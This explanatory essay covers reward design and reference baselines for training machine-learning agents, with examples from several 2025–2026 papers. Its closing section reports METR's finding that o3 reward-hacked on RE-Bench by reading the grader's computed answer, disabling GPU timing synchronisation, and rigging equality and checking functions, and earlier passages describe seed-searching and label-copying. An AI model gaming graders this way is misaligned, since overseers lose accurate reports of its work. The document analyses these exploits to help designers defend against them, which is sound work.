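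Even after rerunning the reference, a speedup still depends on the machine, since a change that helps on a processor with a large cache may do little on another processor. When Budanaz and colleagues moved their agents' programs to a second machine, the ranking of the speedups stayed similar (a rank correlation of at least 0.84), but individual speedups could still have changed. The designer should therefore name the grading machine and keep using it.

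Submitting the starting solution unchanged and checking that it earns zero takes little effort and catches most of these faults. Liu and colleagues did this for all 32 of their programs, grading each once. The measured speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999, so a claimed gain of 1% or 2% on these programs is weak evidence of improvement. A grader that compared submissions with a stored time from an old machine would have failed this check.

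Storing the score is usually better for accuracy, provided that the designer measures it many times and measures it again whenever the software or hardware changes. Many measurements are needed because the score is noisy.

### What ten seeds are worth

Training a model usually involves random numbers, which set its initial weights and the order of the training data. The seed determines these numbers, so the same code with a different seed gives a slightly different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one recipe repeatedly, changing only the seed, and the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which comes from having a limited number of test questions. The error bars that papers usually print cover only the sampling variance.

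Suppose the reference's true accuracy, meaning its average over very many seeds, is 0.800, and single-seed results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.004. An agent makes a change that has no effect, trains with ten seeds and submits the best result.

Each run has an even chance of landing above 0.800. The chance that all ten land below it is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, so the agent beats the reference 99.9% of the time.

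Its apparent gain can be calculated from the distribution of the best run. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single run scores less than *x* standard deviations above the mean, the probability that all ten do is Φ(*x*)<sup>10</sup>. The best run therefore averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.800 + 1.54 × 0.004 ≈ 0.806.

The designer might require a win by two standard deviations, or a score above 0.808. A single run passes this bar 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten runs with different seeds passes is 1 − 0.977<sup>10</sup>, or about 21%. With forty seeds, it is 60%. Raising the bar to about 0.810 would lower the chance for ten seeds to 5%, but the agent can always run more seeds. A higher bar also rejects real improvements of half a percentage point.

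This matters more in training than in evaluation. If the reward depends on scoring above 0.808, an attempt that runs ten seeds earns it about nine times as often as an attempt that runs one. Training would therefore favour searching through seeds, even though the resulting method is no better than the reference.

### Fresh seeds and a single grading

The grader can remove this advantage by running the submitted code again with seeds that the agent did not choose. The expected score of the agent's useless change is then 0.800, whatever the agent did before. If the grader averages four fresh runs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.004/√4 = 0.002, so a bar at 0.804 is as strict as a bar at 0.808 for a single run.

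This requires the agent to submit code and the grader to run the training. In MLE-bench and PostTrainBench the agent submits predictions or a finished model, so any gain from a lucky seed is part of the submission. Some of that gain may be real, because one seed can produce a model that is slightly better on new data than another seed's. The fair comparison is then with a reference that the designer chose in the same way, by taking the best of a similar number of seeds on the development data.

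Repeated selection on a small set of examples can inflate scores far more than in the example above. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. This is simpler than research, but the selection step is the same. When the selection set had 16 items, the final score on it exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a tool for improving prompts, showed the same effect when it selected on 16 items. By its own scores, it gained 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task of sorting banking queries, it gained 18.8 points by its own scores, but the real gain was 1.2.

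Hu and Tang then scored the starting and current versions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used, and removed the bias on average. A single estimate was still off by about 5.7 points, so a few dozen fresh items can rule out an enormous gain but can't confirm a small one.

Several stricter rules for accepting candidates during the search were also tested, such as choosing a candidate on one half of the items and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. None of them beat simple keep-if-better over whole runs, and a strict significance test missed most of the available gain on one task. A fresh final measurement makes the reported gain more accurate, but stricter rules during the search may not produce a better result.

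The final measurement only works if it happens once, because an agent that can submit ten times and see each score can pick the best of ten on the test data, even when the grader uses fresh seeds. Budanaz and colleagues therefore generate the inputs from two secret seeds, one for the scores an agent can request while it works and one for the final grade. They recommend allowing unlimited score requests but only one submission. Wang and colleagues also withhold scores on the held-out test set while the solvers work.

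Some agent systems apply similar checks to their own results. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the system runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise, then reruns the agent's best result with new seeds before crediting it. It excludes any rerun whose training loss is more than twice the original's, in case another job slowed the rerun down. This rule is reasonable, but a designer who copies it should set the cutoff in advance, because dropping bad runs also raises the average.

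*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule that takes less compute. The system accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations at once, and reruns a smaller gain with a second seed. If the second run only has to beat the reference again, the rule gives weak protection against useless changes. In the example, a useless change is accepted at once 2.3% of the time. It shows a smaller gain 47.7% of the time, and then passes the rerun half the time. Each useless idea therefore has about a 26% chance of being accepted, and an agent may try dozens.

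### Measuring the reference more than once

The reference score contains noise too. If the designer runs the reference once and stores the result, the stored score will be off by more than 0.004 in about one case in three. Unlike the noise in an agent's score, this error doesn't average out over many attempts, because every agent is compared with the same number. If the stored score is 0.795, every agent gets a bonus of 0.005 for as long as the environment is in use. An agent that makes no real change and takes the best of ten seeds beats a single stored run 10 times out of 11.

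Averaging 16 runs cuts the standard deviation of the stored accuracy from 0.004 to 0.001. The designer does these runs only once, which is the main advantage of storing the accuracy over rerunning the reference at every grading.

Halving the gain that the designer wants to detect quadruples the number of runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. By the same formula, detecting a gain of 0.004 in the example would take 16 runs each of the reference and the submission. If the designer has already measured the reference so often that its error is negligible, 8 runs of the submission are enough.

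Gains of this size are common in practice. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve on reproduced baselines in scientific machine learning. On one benchmark, four runs gave relative improvements of 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%. Any of the first three could have been published as a win, while the fourth would have counted as a failure. Similarly, in *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, 0.95 was the best value of one training setting on two seeds, but on the third seed 0.92 was best and 0.95 scored 2.2% worse.

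Larger gains are not always more consistent across runs. On another benchmark in *Automating ML for Science*, the improvement depended on finding an unusual way to write the training objective, and the agent found it in only two of four runs. Rerunning the submitted code tests whether the method works, but measuring how often the agent would find it requires repeating the agent's whole attempt.

### Accepting gains smaller than the error

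An agent that understood the noise would run more tests before keeping a small gain. Wang and colleagues looked for this behavior in the logs of their solver sessions, 139 of which recorded both scores and standard errors. For each new version the agent accepted as an improvement, they checked whether the gain over the best earlier version was smaller than the standard error of the new score. It was smaller for 73% of the improvements Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted and 44% of those Claude Opus 5 accepted.

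These figures don't show that 73% of the gains were false. Both versions usually ran on the same development instances, so their errors partly cancel, and the standard error of one score overstates the uncertainty of the difference. Keeping a change that is slightly better on average can also be sensible when nothing better is available. The 139 sessions are only about a tenth of the 1,440 in the study, and those with usable logs may not be typical.

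Still, the weaker model accepted such gains much more often, and even the stronger one did so in nearly half of its recorded improvements. An agent like this will often count a score as beating the reference when it has only reached the upper end of the reference's own noise. The study did not train the models on these scores, so it doesn't show whether a reward measured on fresh data would teach them to check more carefully. A reward based on their own development scores would give them no reason to check.

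### Matching the conditions of a human leaderboard

Nobody can rerun thousands of Kaggle teams, so the scores on a human leaderboard are always stored ones. The designer can only try to bring the agent's conditions close to those under which people earned the scores.

For MLE-bench, the main obstacle was the test data. Where Kaggle had not released the test labels, Chan and colleagues normally set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set. They made exceptions where that split was unreasonable. For example, the New York taxi competition has 55 million training examples, so a 10% split would have produced more than five million test examples. They kept the test set at its original size of 9,914.

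They then checked whether the new test sets resembled the old ones. They graded each competition's sample submission, a placeholder file that shows entrants the format, and confirmed that it scored about the same on both. They also report that sample and gold submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. The sample submission can reveal an obvious mistake, such as a changed balance of classes or a wrongly implemented metric, but it is little help in judging whether the new test items are harder to predict. The gold submissions are a better check because they test the end of the scale where medals are awarded.

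These checks did not catch everything. In the rebuilt version of a speech-recognition competition, the script does not keep the speakers in the training and test sets separate, so a model may be tested on voices it was trained on.

Small test sets are another difficulty. The 2020 plant disease competition originally had 1,821 test images, and the rebuilt version has about 182, so the random error from the choice of test images is about 3.2 (√10) times as large. According to *MLZero*, the silver and bronze cut-offs there are 0.9747 and 0.9736, only 0.0011 apart. In the Vesuvius competition, on reading ancient scrolls, the new test set is one sample out of three.

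Chan and colleagues concede several other differences from the original competitions:

| | Kaggle entrants | Agents in MLE-bench | Probably helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Often weeks or months | 24 hours | Entrants |
| Hardware | A free 16 GB P100 GPU, or their own machines | One 24 GB A10 GPU, 36 virtual processors and 440 GB of memory | Unclear |
| Tools | Those available at the time | Often newer ones | Agents |
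| Feedback | Often up to five scored submissions a day | A format check without a score | Entrants |
| Training data | All of it | Usually about 90%, where they rebuilt the split | Entrants, slightly |

MLE-bench expects scores to be comparable with the human leaderboard, "especially on average". That is plausible for the share of medals over 75 competitions, where some of the differences may cancel out. It is less reassuring for a reward, because an agent in training is rewarded for each competition separately and will get the highest rewards where the conditions happen to favour it. A likely example is an old image competition that a modern pretrained model wins easily.

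Comparisons between agents don't depend on the human conditions in the same way, but the agents' conditions still need to match. *Praxist* (2026) graded all its MLE-bench runs with the same program on one pool of hardware. It deliberately didn't compare them with the public agent leaderboard, whose entries follow different run conventions and average several seeds.

Medals make any remaining noise more visible. In the toxic comment competition, the gold and bronze cut-offs are only 0.0010 apart. Suppose an agent's method truly scores 0.9869, just above the silver cut-off, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 between seeds. The same method would then win gold 16% of the time, silver 50%, bronze 19% and nothing 16%. Ko and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the average share of human entries that a submission beats, and report medals only for comparison with MLE-bench.

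## Turning the score into a reward

After measuring the reference, the designer needs a formula that turns the agent's score into a reward. The reference value has no effect on what the agent learns under one common formula, but under another, a badly placed reference can stop the agent from learning at all.

The reward formulas below use up to four numbers: the agent's score on the held-out test set (*s*), the starting solution's score (*w*), the reference's score (*b*), and a target (*u*), which the designer sets near the best score that seems possible. The formulas assume that higher scores are better.

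| Reward | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Difference | *s* − *b* |
| Threshold | 1 if *s* is above *b*, otherwise 0 |
| Normalised score | (*s* − *w*) / (*u* − *w*) |
| Capped score | (*s* − *w*) / (*b* − *w*), but never more than 1 |

### Paying the difference

In the earlier example, subtracting a frozen reference didn't change the order of the four attempts. It doesn't change the order of policies, the ways of behaving that training can produce, either. If one policy scores 0.82 on average and another 0.81, the first is ahead by 0.01 whether the designer subtracts 0.80 or 0.50, so the best policy is the same for every value of *b*.

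The individual training steps also stay the same on average. For each attempt, the training process computes a direction *g* in which to move the model's parameters to make that attempt more likely. In symbols, *g* is ∇ log π, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability π that the model gives the attempt. The process then moves the parameters along the average of reward × *g*. With a difference reward, this is

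average of (*s* − *b*) × *g* = average of *s* × *g* − *b* × average of *g*

and the last term is zero. Each attempt occurs with probability π, so the average of *g* is Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. In other words, the model can't make all its possible attempts more likely at once.

Suppose the model picks method A, which scores 0.83, or method B, which scores 0.79, with equal probability, and a single parameter controls how often it picks A. Then *g* is +0.5 when it picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. If the reward is the raw score, the possible updates are +0.415 and −0.395, which average 0.010. If the designer subtracts a reference of 0.80, the updates are +0.015 and +0.005, which also average 0.010. Subtracting the reference makes single updates vary much less without changing their average.

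GRPO gets this benefit without a reference, because subtracting the group's average cancels any constant added to all the rewards. In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a version that also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying all the rewards on a task by a constant makes practically no difference either. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), the reward for a valid submission was the grader's raw score, and rescaling the rewards to a range from 0 to 1 made no significant difference.

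The cancellation fails if the grader doesn't subtract *b* from every attempt. Suppose the reference is 0.80 and a submission that crashes earns 0. A working submission with an accuracy of 0.78 earns −0.02, so training favours the crash. Cai and colleagues avoid this by giving invalid submissions 0 and valid ones at least 0. The same problem could arise with the environments of Wang and colleagues, where a model judge gives zero reward to any submission that breaks the rules. On their normalised scale, honest work that is worse than the starting solution has a negative score. A designer who trained on that scale would have to give cheating less than the worst honest result, or raise all negative scores to zero.

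With a difference reward, the main benefit of freezing the reference is that the agent can't change *b*. How carefully the designer tunes the reference affects how people read the results and compare tasks, but not the expected update.

### Paying only for a win

A threshold reward does depend on the value of *b*. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a task, the number Cai and colleagues use, and each passes the threshold with probability *p*. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the group's average, and training learns nothing from the group. The probability of this is *p*<sup>8</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>:

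| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that all eight earn the same |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

At a 2% success rate, only about one group in seven is informative, so the agent needs about 54 attempts on average to produce one informative group. At 0.1%, it needs about 1,000. With MLE-bench's limit of 24 hours per attempt, 1,000 attempts could take nearly three years on one machine.

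The table is symmetric, so a reference that almost nobody can reach gives as little information as a stale one that almost everybody beats. The designer can tell them apart by the average reward, which is near 0 for the hard reference and near 1 for the stale one. An agent that improves by training on other tasks may eventually start to pass the hard threshold, but a threshold it already passes 98% of the time will only become less useful.

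Cai and colleagues found both kinds of task in their pool and tried to spend little computing time on them. They give each task a priority equal to the standard deviation of its latest group of rewards, up to a limit, multiplied by 1 minus their average. Their own reward is graded, but the rule is easiest to understand with a pass-or-fail reward. Ignoring the limit and using long-run averages, the priority is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (1 − *p*), which is highest when the agent passes one time in four. The priority is 0.137 for a task the agent passes 2% of the time and 0.003 for one it passes 98% of the time, so the rule gives much higher priority to hard tasks than to easy ones that are equally uninformative. The priority depends on the level of the reward as well as the differences between attempts, so if a designer added 0.3 to every reward on a task, the gradient would stay the same but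 the rule would treat the task as closer to mastered.

A threshold also affects how much the reward favours risky methods. Suppose the reference is 0.80. One method always scores 0.79, and another scores 0.82 three times in ten and 0.60 otherwise. The safe method never gets a reward. The risky one gets an average reward of 0.3, so training favours it, even though its average accuracy is only 0.67. In most practical uses, an agent that can submit only one result per task would do better with the safe method.

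A designer can ignore trivial gains by setting the threshold above the reference, as MLAgentBench did with its 10% rule. When the baseline is already strong, the designer could keep the margin within reach by applying it to the error rate instead of the score. Cutting an error rate of 0.05 by 10% requires an accuracy of 0.955, and cutting an error rate of 0.50 by 10% requires 0.55. Both are possible, though the gain of half a percentage point in the first case may be within the noise between seeds.

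### Medals and leaderboard ranks

Chan and colleagues' headline metric for MLE-bench is the share of attempts that win any medal, so it uses only the lowest of the three medal thresholds. This is easy to understand as a summary of an evaluation, but as a reward it would give no signal on many tasks. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, no attempt won a gold medal on 12 of the 17 tasks, and none won any medal on nine. More than half of the golds came from a single task with a small leaderboard, so an agent trained to win golds on these tasks would learn mainly from that one.

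Designers can reduce the silence by paying for several thresholds. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained agents with the following reward, whose parts add up to 1:

| What the agent achieves | Payment | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts its reasoning in the required format at every step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Produces a valid submission | 0.3 | 0.4 |
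| Beats the "median" threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Beats the "bronze" threshold | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Beats the "silver" threshold | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Beats the "gold" threshold | 0.1 | 1.0 |

To see why the steps help, suppose an agent's valid submissions fall below the median threshold 60% of the time, reach only the median 25% of the time, and win bronze 10%, silver 4% and gold 1% of the time. If only gold earns a reward, all four attempts in a group, the size that Zhou and colleagues use, get the same reward 96% of the time. If the reward rises at every threshold, this happens 13% of the time.

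These thresholds come from frozen baselines in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues had AI agents invent small machine learning tasks with 50 to 200 examples each, modelled on 60 MLE-bench competitions. The tasks were new because shrinking the original datasets would have changed the test sets and made the human leaderboards invalid. For each task, one agent specified several baseline methods of increasing complexity, another wrote the code that trained and scored them, and a third wrote the resulting thresholds into the grader. A task passed an automatic check only if its thresholds were in the right order and the highest one beat a file of random predictions. The check didn't compare the lower thresholds with the random file, so some of them could in principle be no better than guessing.

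A leaderboard provides many more thresholds than medals do. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a collection of machine learning tasks for agents, uses a reward called HumanRank, which is 1 − *p*/*N* for a submission that takes place *p* among *N* entries. In the insults competition, with 50 teams, fifth place would earn 0.90, tenth place 0.80 and twentieth place 0.60, and each team overtaken adds 0.02. HumanRank is therefore roughly the average of 50 threshold rewards, one for each human entry. *MLE-Dojo* computes it separately on the public and private leaderboards and averages the two. It uses HumanRank because medals are too coarse to reward small improvements, and raw scores from different competitions have different ranges.

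The thresholds are unevenly spaced because they are the scores that human entrants got. Ko and colleagues give the example of a competition on converting written English into spoken form, where an accuracy of 0.964 beats about 6% of the entries and 0.990 beats about 47%. A gain of 0.026 therefore raises the reward by about 0.41. Elsewhere on a leaderboard, the same gain might add almost nothing. A large reward for passing a cluster of teams makes sense if they are stuck at a score because getting past it takes a real idea, but less sense if they all submitted the same public notebook.

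Cai and colleagues combine a leaderboard rank with a reference that moves. Their agent works in single steps: it drafts a solution, repairs a broken one, or improves a working one. If *h* is the HumanRank of the new version and *h*<sub>0</sub> that of the version it started from, the reward for a valid submission is

(1 − α) × *h* + α × max(0, (*h* − *h*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *h*<sub>0</sub>))

where α is between 0 and 1 (the published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent improves a solution from 0.60 to 0.70. It earns 0.35 for the new rank and 0.125 for having closed a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, a total of 0.475. If it makes the solution worse, it earns only the first part. For drafts and repairs, *h*<sub>0</sub> is 0 and the reward is almost exactly the rank itself.

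The agent has little incentive to start with a deliberately weak solution, even though the moving part of this reference comes from its own earlier work. All attempts in a group start from the same version, so no attempt can lower its own *h*<sub>0</sub>. Training also optimises each step separately, so a weak draft gets a lower reward at the step where the agent writes it, and later gains don't make up for that.

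### Normalising the score

A normalised score gives partial credit and also makes tasks with different metrics comparable. In Wang and colleagues' weather task, lower errors are better, but the formula needs no change, because the signs cancel. With errors of 1.786 for the starting solution, 1.390 for the reference and 1.156 for the target, the reference gets

(1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786) = −0.396 / −0.630 ≈ 0.629

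and an agent that reduces the error to 1.300 gets about 0.771. The reward rises with every reduction in the error, whether or not the agent has passed the reference. In another of their environments, where a walking robot has to choose its next foothold, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.15, 0.33 and 0.58 at the end of three successive sessions. A normalised reward would have paid for each of these steps. A threshold at 0.60 would have paid nothing for any of them.

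The disadvantage is that the gap between *w* and *u* determines how much the task counts. In the MLE-bench competition from December 2021, the gold cut-off is 0.003 above the median. In the pizza competition, the difference is 0.3795. If the reward were 0 at the median and 1 at the gold cut-off, an improvement of 0.001 would be worth about 0.33 in the first competition and 0.003 in the second. Training on the sum of these rewards would give the first competition more than 100 times as much weight per unit of accuracy, and most of what it rewarded there would probably be differences between seeds.

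Dividing by the standard deviation of each group, as GRPO often does, removes this problem because the gap between *w* and *u* cancels out. But it creates a similar one, because tiny random differences then move the model as much as real ones. Four attempts with accuracies of 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83 get adjusted rewards of about −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, and four attempts at 0.8000, 0.8001, 0.8003 and 0.8004 get exactly the same ones. Whichever method the designer uses, a task shouldn't be in the training set if the distance from *w* to *u* is only a few times the noise.

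Changing *u* rescales the rewards without changing the order of the attempts. If the designer of the weather task had put 1 at the reference instead of the target, every reward would have been 1.59 times as large. A normalised reward still works when the target is out of reach, as some of Wang and colleagues' targets may be, whereas a threshold set at an unattainable target would never give any reward.

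The scale can also be logarithmic. Lupidi and colleagues first convert each score to −log<sub>10</sub> of its distance from a perfect score, then place 0 at the worst score that any agent achieved and 1 at the best published score. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.999, since both reduce the remaining error tenfold. On the sentence task, the published accuracy is 0.905 and an agent reached 0.931. If the worst agent scored 0.50, an accuracy of 0.931 gets 1.19 on this scale, compared with 1.06 on a linear one.

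Lupidi and colleagues use the scale to compare agents, and it works well for that, but it would need two changes before it could serve as a reward. First, the zero point would have to be frozen. Otherwise, if a new agent scored 0.30 on the same task, an old result of 0.80 would rise from 0.55 to 0.63 without any change in the work. Second, the scale would need an upper limit. Without one, an accuracy of 0.9999 would get 5.1, and a perfect score would get infinity. Very high scores are also the most likely to come from a data leak, so the scale would give its largest rewards to suspicious results.

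### Capping the reward at the reference

A designer can limit such rewards by capping the reward at 1 when the agent reaches the reference. But the designer's effort on the reference then limits what the agent can learn from the task. Suppose the starting solution scores 0.70 and the reference 0.80, and three attempts score 0.81, 0.84 and 0.90. All three receive a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour the best method over the one that barely passed. If the designer had spent another month and raised the reference to 0.88, the rewards would have been 0.61, 0.78 and 1, and training would have favoured the best attempt.

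In the weather task, a cap at the published method would leave the last 37% of the distance to the target unrewarded. Zhou and colleagues' training run has the same kind of ceiling. In one of its tasks, the agent classifies road damage in blurred images, and the gold threshold is 0.68 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores over all types of damage. A submission that scores 0.69 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.95. HumanRank also has a ceiling, because an agent that has overtaken every human entrant can't gain by improving further.

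A cap can make the agent prefer the worse of two methods. Suppose one method always scores 0.81, and another scores 0.90 half the time and 0.78 the other half. With *w* at 0.70 and *b* at 0.80, the capped reward is 1 for the first method and averages 0.9 for the second. Without the cap, the first earns 1.1 and the second averages 1.4. The cap pushes an agent above the reference towards safe methods, whereas the threshold in the earlier example pushed an agent below the reference towards risk. Favouring safe methods is reasonable for routine engineering, but it discourages the uncertain ideas that research depends on.

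How often the cap takes effect depends on how high the reference score is. Only 1.58% of the agent-task combinations in AIRS-Bench exceeded the published score, so a cap would rarely have mattered for the agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested, which used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model beat the reference in 68 environments, and a cap would have hidden the difference between a narrow win and a large one in all of them.

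An uncapped reward has a different risk, because one measurement error can dominate training. Suppose an agent must speed up a program, the reference achieves a speedup of 2, and a fault in the timing code lets one attempt appear 1,000 times as fast. The starting solution has a speedup of 1, so the normalised reward is 999. If training adds up rewards directly, this single result outweighs hundreds of correctly timed ones.

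Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the damage but doesn't remove it. In a group of eight, the largest possible adjusted reward is √7 ≈ 2.65, however large the raw reward is, and the faulty attempt gets about this much. The seven honest attempts all get about −0.38 because the differences between them are tiny compared with the outlier, so training no longer favors good honest attempts over poor ones. A cap at the reference would prevent this if several honest attempts also reached the reference, since they would then earn as much as the faulty one. If none of them did, the faulty attempt would still be reinforced the most.

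The best compromise is probably to cap the reward at a target well above the reference, preferably a provable bound. Honest attempts can't exceed such a bound, so the cap doesn't reduce their reward. A score above it must come from a fault in the grader, the data or the bound itself, and the designer can withhold the reward until someone has found the cause. Where no bound exists, the designer could give full reward up to the reference and reward gains above it at a lower rate. In the example with two methods, halving the rate above 0.80 would give the first method 1.05 and the second 1.15, so the more ambitious method would still get the higher reward.

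### Training runs with these rewards

Several groups have trained agents on machine learning tasks with scores from a grader, and most of them measured the effect on MLE-Bench-Lite, the 22 competitions of MLE-bench with the lowest complexity. Apart from Zhou and colleagues and Cai and colleagues, *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained two models on a pool of 5,758 tasks, with scores that it converted to a common direction and then normalised. *MLExpert* (2026) compared several ways of learning from the results of executed code. The last two columns of the table give the share of tasks on which the agent won any medal:

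| Training run | Basis of the reward | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, 8B model | Fixed thresholds | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 14B model | Fixed thresholds | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 30B model | Fixed thresholds | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Cai and colleagues, 30B model | Human leaderboard and improvement on the previous version | 27.3% | 51.5% |
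| *Frontis-MA1*, 30B model | Normalised task score | 34.9% | 53.0% |
| *Frontis-MA1*, 35B model | Normalised task score | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| *MLExpert*, with GRPO | Whole attempts | 62.1% | 56.1% |
| *MLExpert*, with its own method | Results during the attempt | 62.1% | 72.7% |

"8B" means eight billion parameters. The rows can't be compared with each other because the agents had different tools and time limits. For example, Cai and colleagues and *Frontis-MA1* started their 30B models from the same public model, which won medals on 27.3% of the tasks in one setup and 34.9% in the other. This difference, which is unrelated to training, is as large as the gain Cai and colleagues got from ordinary GRPO.

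The results of Zhou and colleagues are the most relevant, because the designers measured the thresholds in advance from baseline methods. The improvement is encouraging, since the agents trained only on invented tasks and then won medals in real competitions. But the benchmark is small, with each task making up 4.5% of it, and the 30B model went from three medals to six and the 14B model from four to five. The 30B model's gain also depended on the framework it ran in. Its medal rate rose from 18.2% to 27.3% with AIRA but stayed at 13.6% with AIDE.

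They also tested a reward that gives 0.1 for the format and 0.9 for passing the gold threshold, with nothing in between. The 30B model then won medals on 13.6% of the tasks, the same as before training, and its share of valid submissions was 86.4% instead of 100%. This fits the calculation about silent thresholds, but the sparse reward also dropped the credit for valid submissions, which may explain some of the weaker results. With the sparse reward, the 14B model won medals on fewer tasks (18.2% against 22.7%) but beat the median more often (31.8% against 27.3%), which suggests that differences of one or two tasks don't mean much here.

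Cai and colleagues trained on 134 competitions from *MLE-Dojo* after removing the 68 that overlap with MLE-bench. The agent made 25,600 attempts over 400 training steps, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts per task. Across three repeats of the evaluation, the final medal rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so the 24-point gain is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

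Their comparisons suggest that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as using a leaderboard in the reward. Ordinary GRPO with the same number of steps reached a medal rate of only 34.9%, less than the 36.4% of a model that imitated successful attempts from the main run. The full method adds a growing pool of half-finished solutions to start from and the priority rule described above. Without the rule, the medal rate fell from 51.5% to 42.7%, and without the pool to 45.5%. The agent probably gained much of its skill in these runs because training avoided tasks on which every attempt earned the same reward.

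In *MLExpert*, imitation alone raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on whole attempts then lowered it to 56.1%, and a variant that weighted the updates by the reward at the end of each attempt gave 60.6%. These drops amount to roughly one task, so they may be noise, but they don't show a benefit. The method that learned from feedback during the attempt reached 66.7%, and 72.7% when it also had a reward for the local trend of the results. An attempt may involve dozens of experiments over many hours, and a single number at the end contains little information about which of them helped, however well the reference is chosen.

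The gains in *Frontis-MA1* come from both imitation and reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the reward contributed. The skill carried over to some extent to NatureBench Lite, a separate set of tasks. The agent matched the best published result on 70% of those tasks with the trained model, up from 50% with the original.

Some training runs used no human leaderboard or designed threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, the 3B model that trained on raw scores had the best result on 8 of 12 MLE-bench tasks, ahead of much larger models that hadn't trained on them. On an essay-scoring task, it improved from 0.331 to 0.746, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.794. Its results are the best of 128 attempts after training, which favours the trained model. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared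 ordinary reinforcement learning on performance scores with a method that also accounts for how long each attempt takes. The second method earned 19.2% more reward on average over 22 tasks at the final time budget, excluding the tasks with the highest and lowest improvements. Success was measured by the reward itself, so we can't tell from this how the agents would do on new tasks.

These experiments vary the formula, the selection of tasks and the learning algorithm, but the results above don't include a comparison where only the strength of the reference changed. Zhou and colleagues changed which thresholds earn a reward, but not how well the methods behind those thresholds were tuned. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with references the designer tuned for an hour and once with references tuned for a week. If the calculations above are right, the two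 runs should give nearly the same results with a difference reward and very different results with a capped or threshold reward.

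## Keeping the reference and the grader out of reach

Freezing the reference stops the agent from lowering the reference score, but the agent can still inflate its own score. If the frozen reference has an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent finds a real improvement to 0.82, it earns 0.02 under a difference reward. An agent that finds the test labels and submits them scores 1.00 and earns 0.20, ten times as much, without changing the reference.

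Freezing the reference also doesn't stop the agent from copying it and submitting it as its own work. The designer therefore has to protect the reference score, the grader, the test data and any usable copy of the reference.

### What o3 did on RE-Bench

Much of the early evidence that agents exploit these gaps comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025. METR ran o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on RE-Bench and on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of the HCAST runs and over 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The figures are for a pre-release version of o3, but the released version behaved similarly. These were evaluations, so o3 received no reward for its scores. METR interprets the cheating as behavior o3 learned earlier, while training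 on similar tasks.

The post gives three examples. In one, o3 had to write a fast GPU program, and the grader compared the output with a correct answer. The submitted program searched the running grader for the answer it had already computed and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In another, o3 changed the test for whether two results are equal so that it always succeeded. In the third, a task about programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the grader's checking function with one that reported success for any answer.

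All three access the grader or a live answer, and none changes a stored threshold. A better-tuned reference or a higher threshold would not have helped, because the fake results were perfect or nearly perfect. The cheating was possible because the submitted code could access the program grading it.

METR offers three possible explanations for the gap between the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench the agent could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software that connects the model to its tools differed. No experiment distinguished between these explanations.

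The human experts who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet only one is known to have cheated in this way. But people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

The true cheating rates for o3 may be higher than the reported ones. On RE-Bench, METR looked for runs with implausibly high scores, then read every run on the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. Reading the runs turned up many more cases, because attempts to cheat often fail and leave the score low. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so a high score doesn't indicate cheating there, and METR had another model read the transcripts instead. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model found four of the five known cases and the search for high scores found three.

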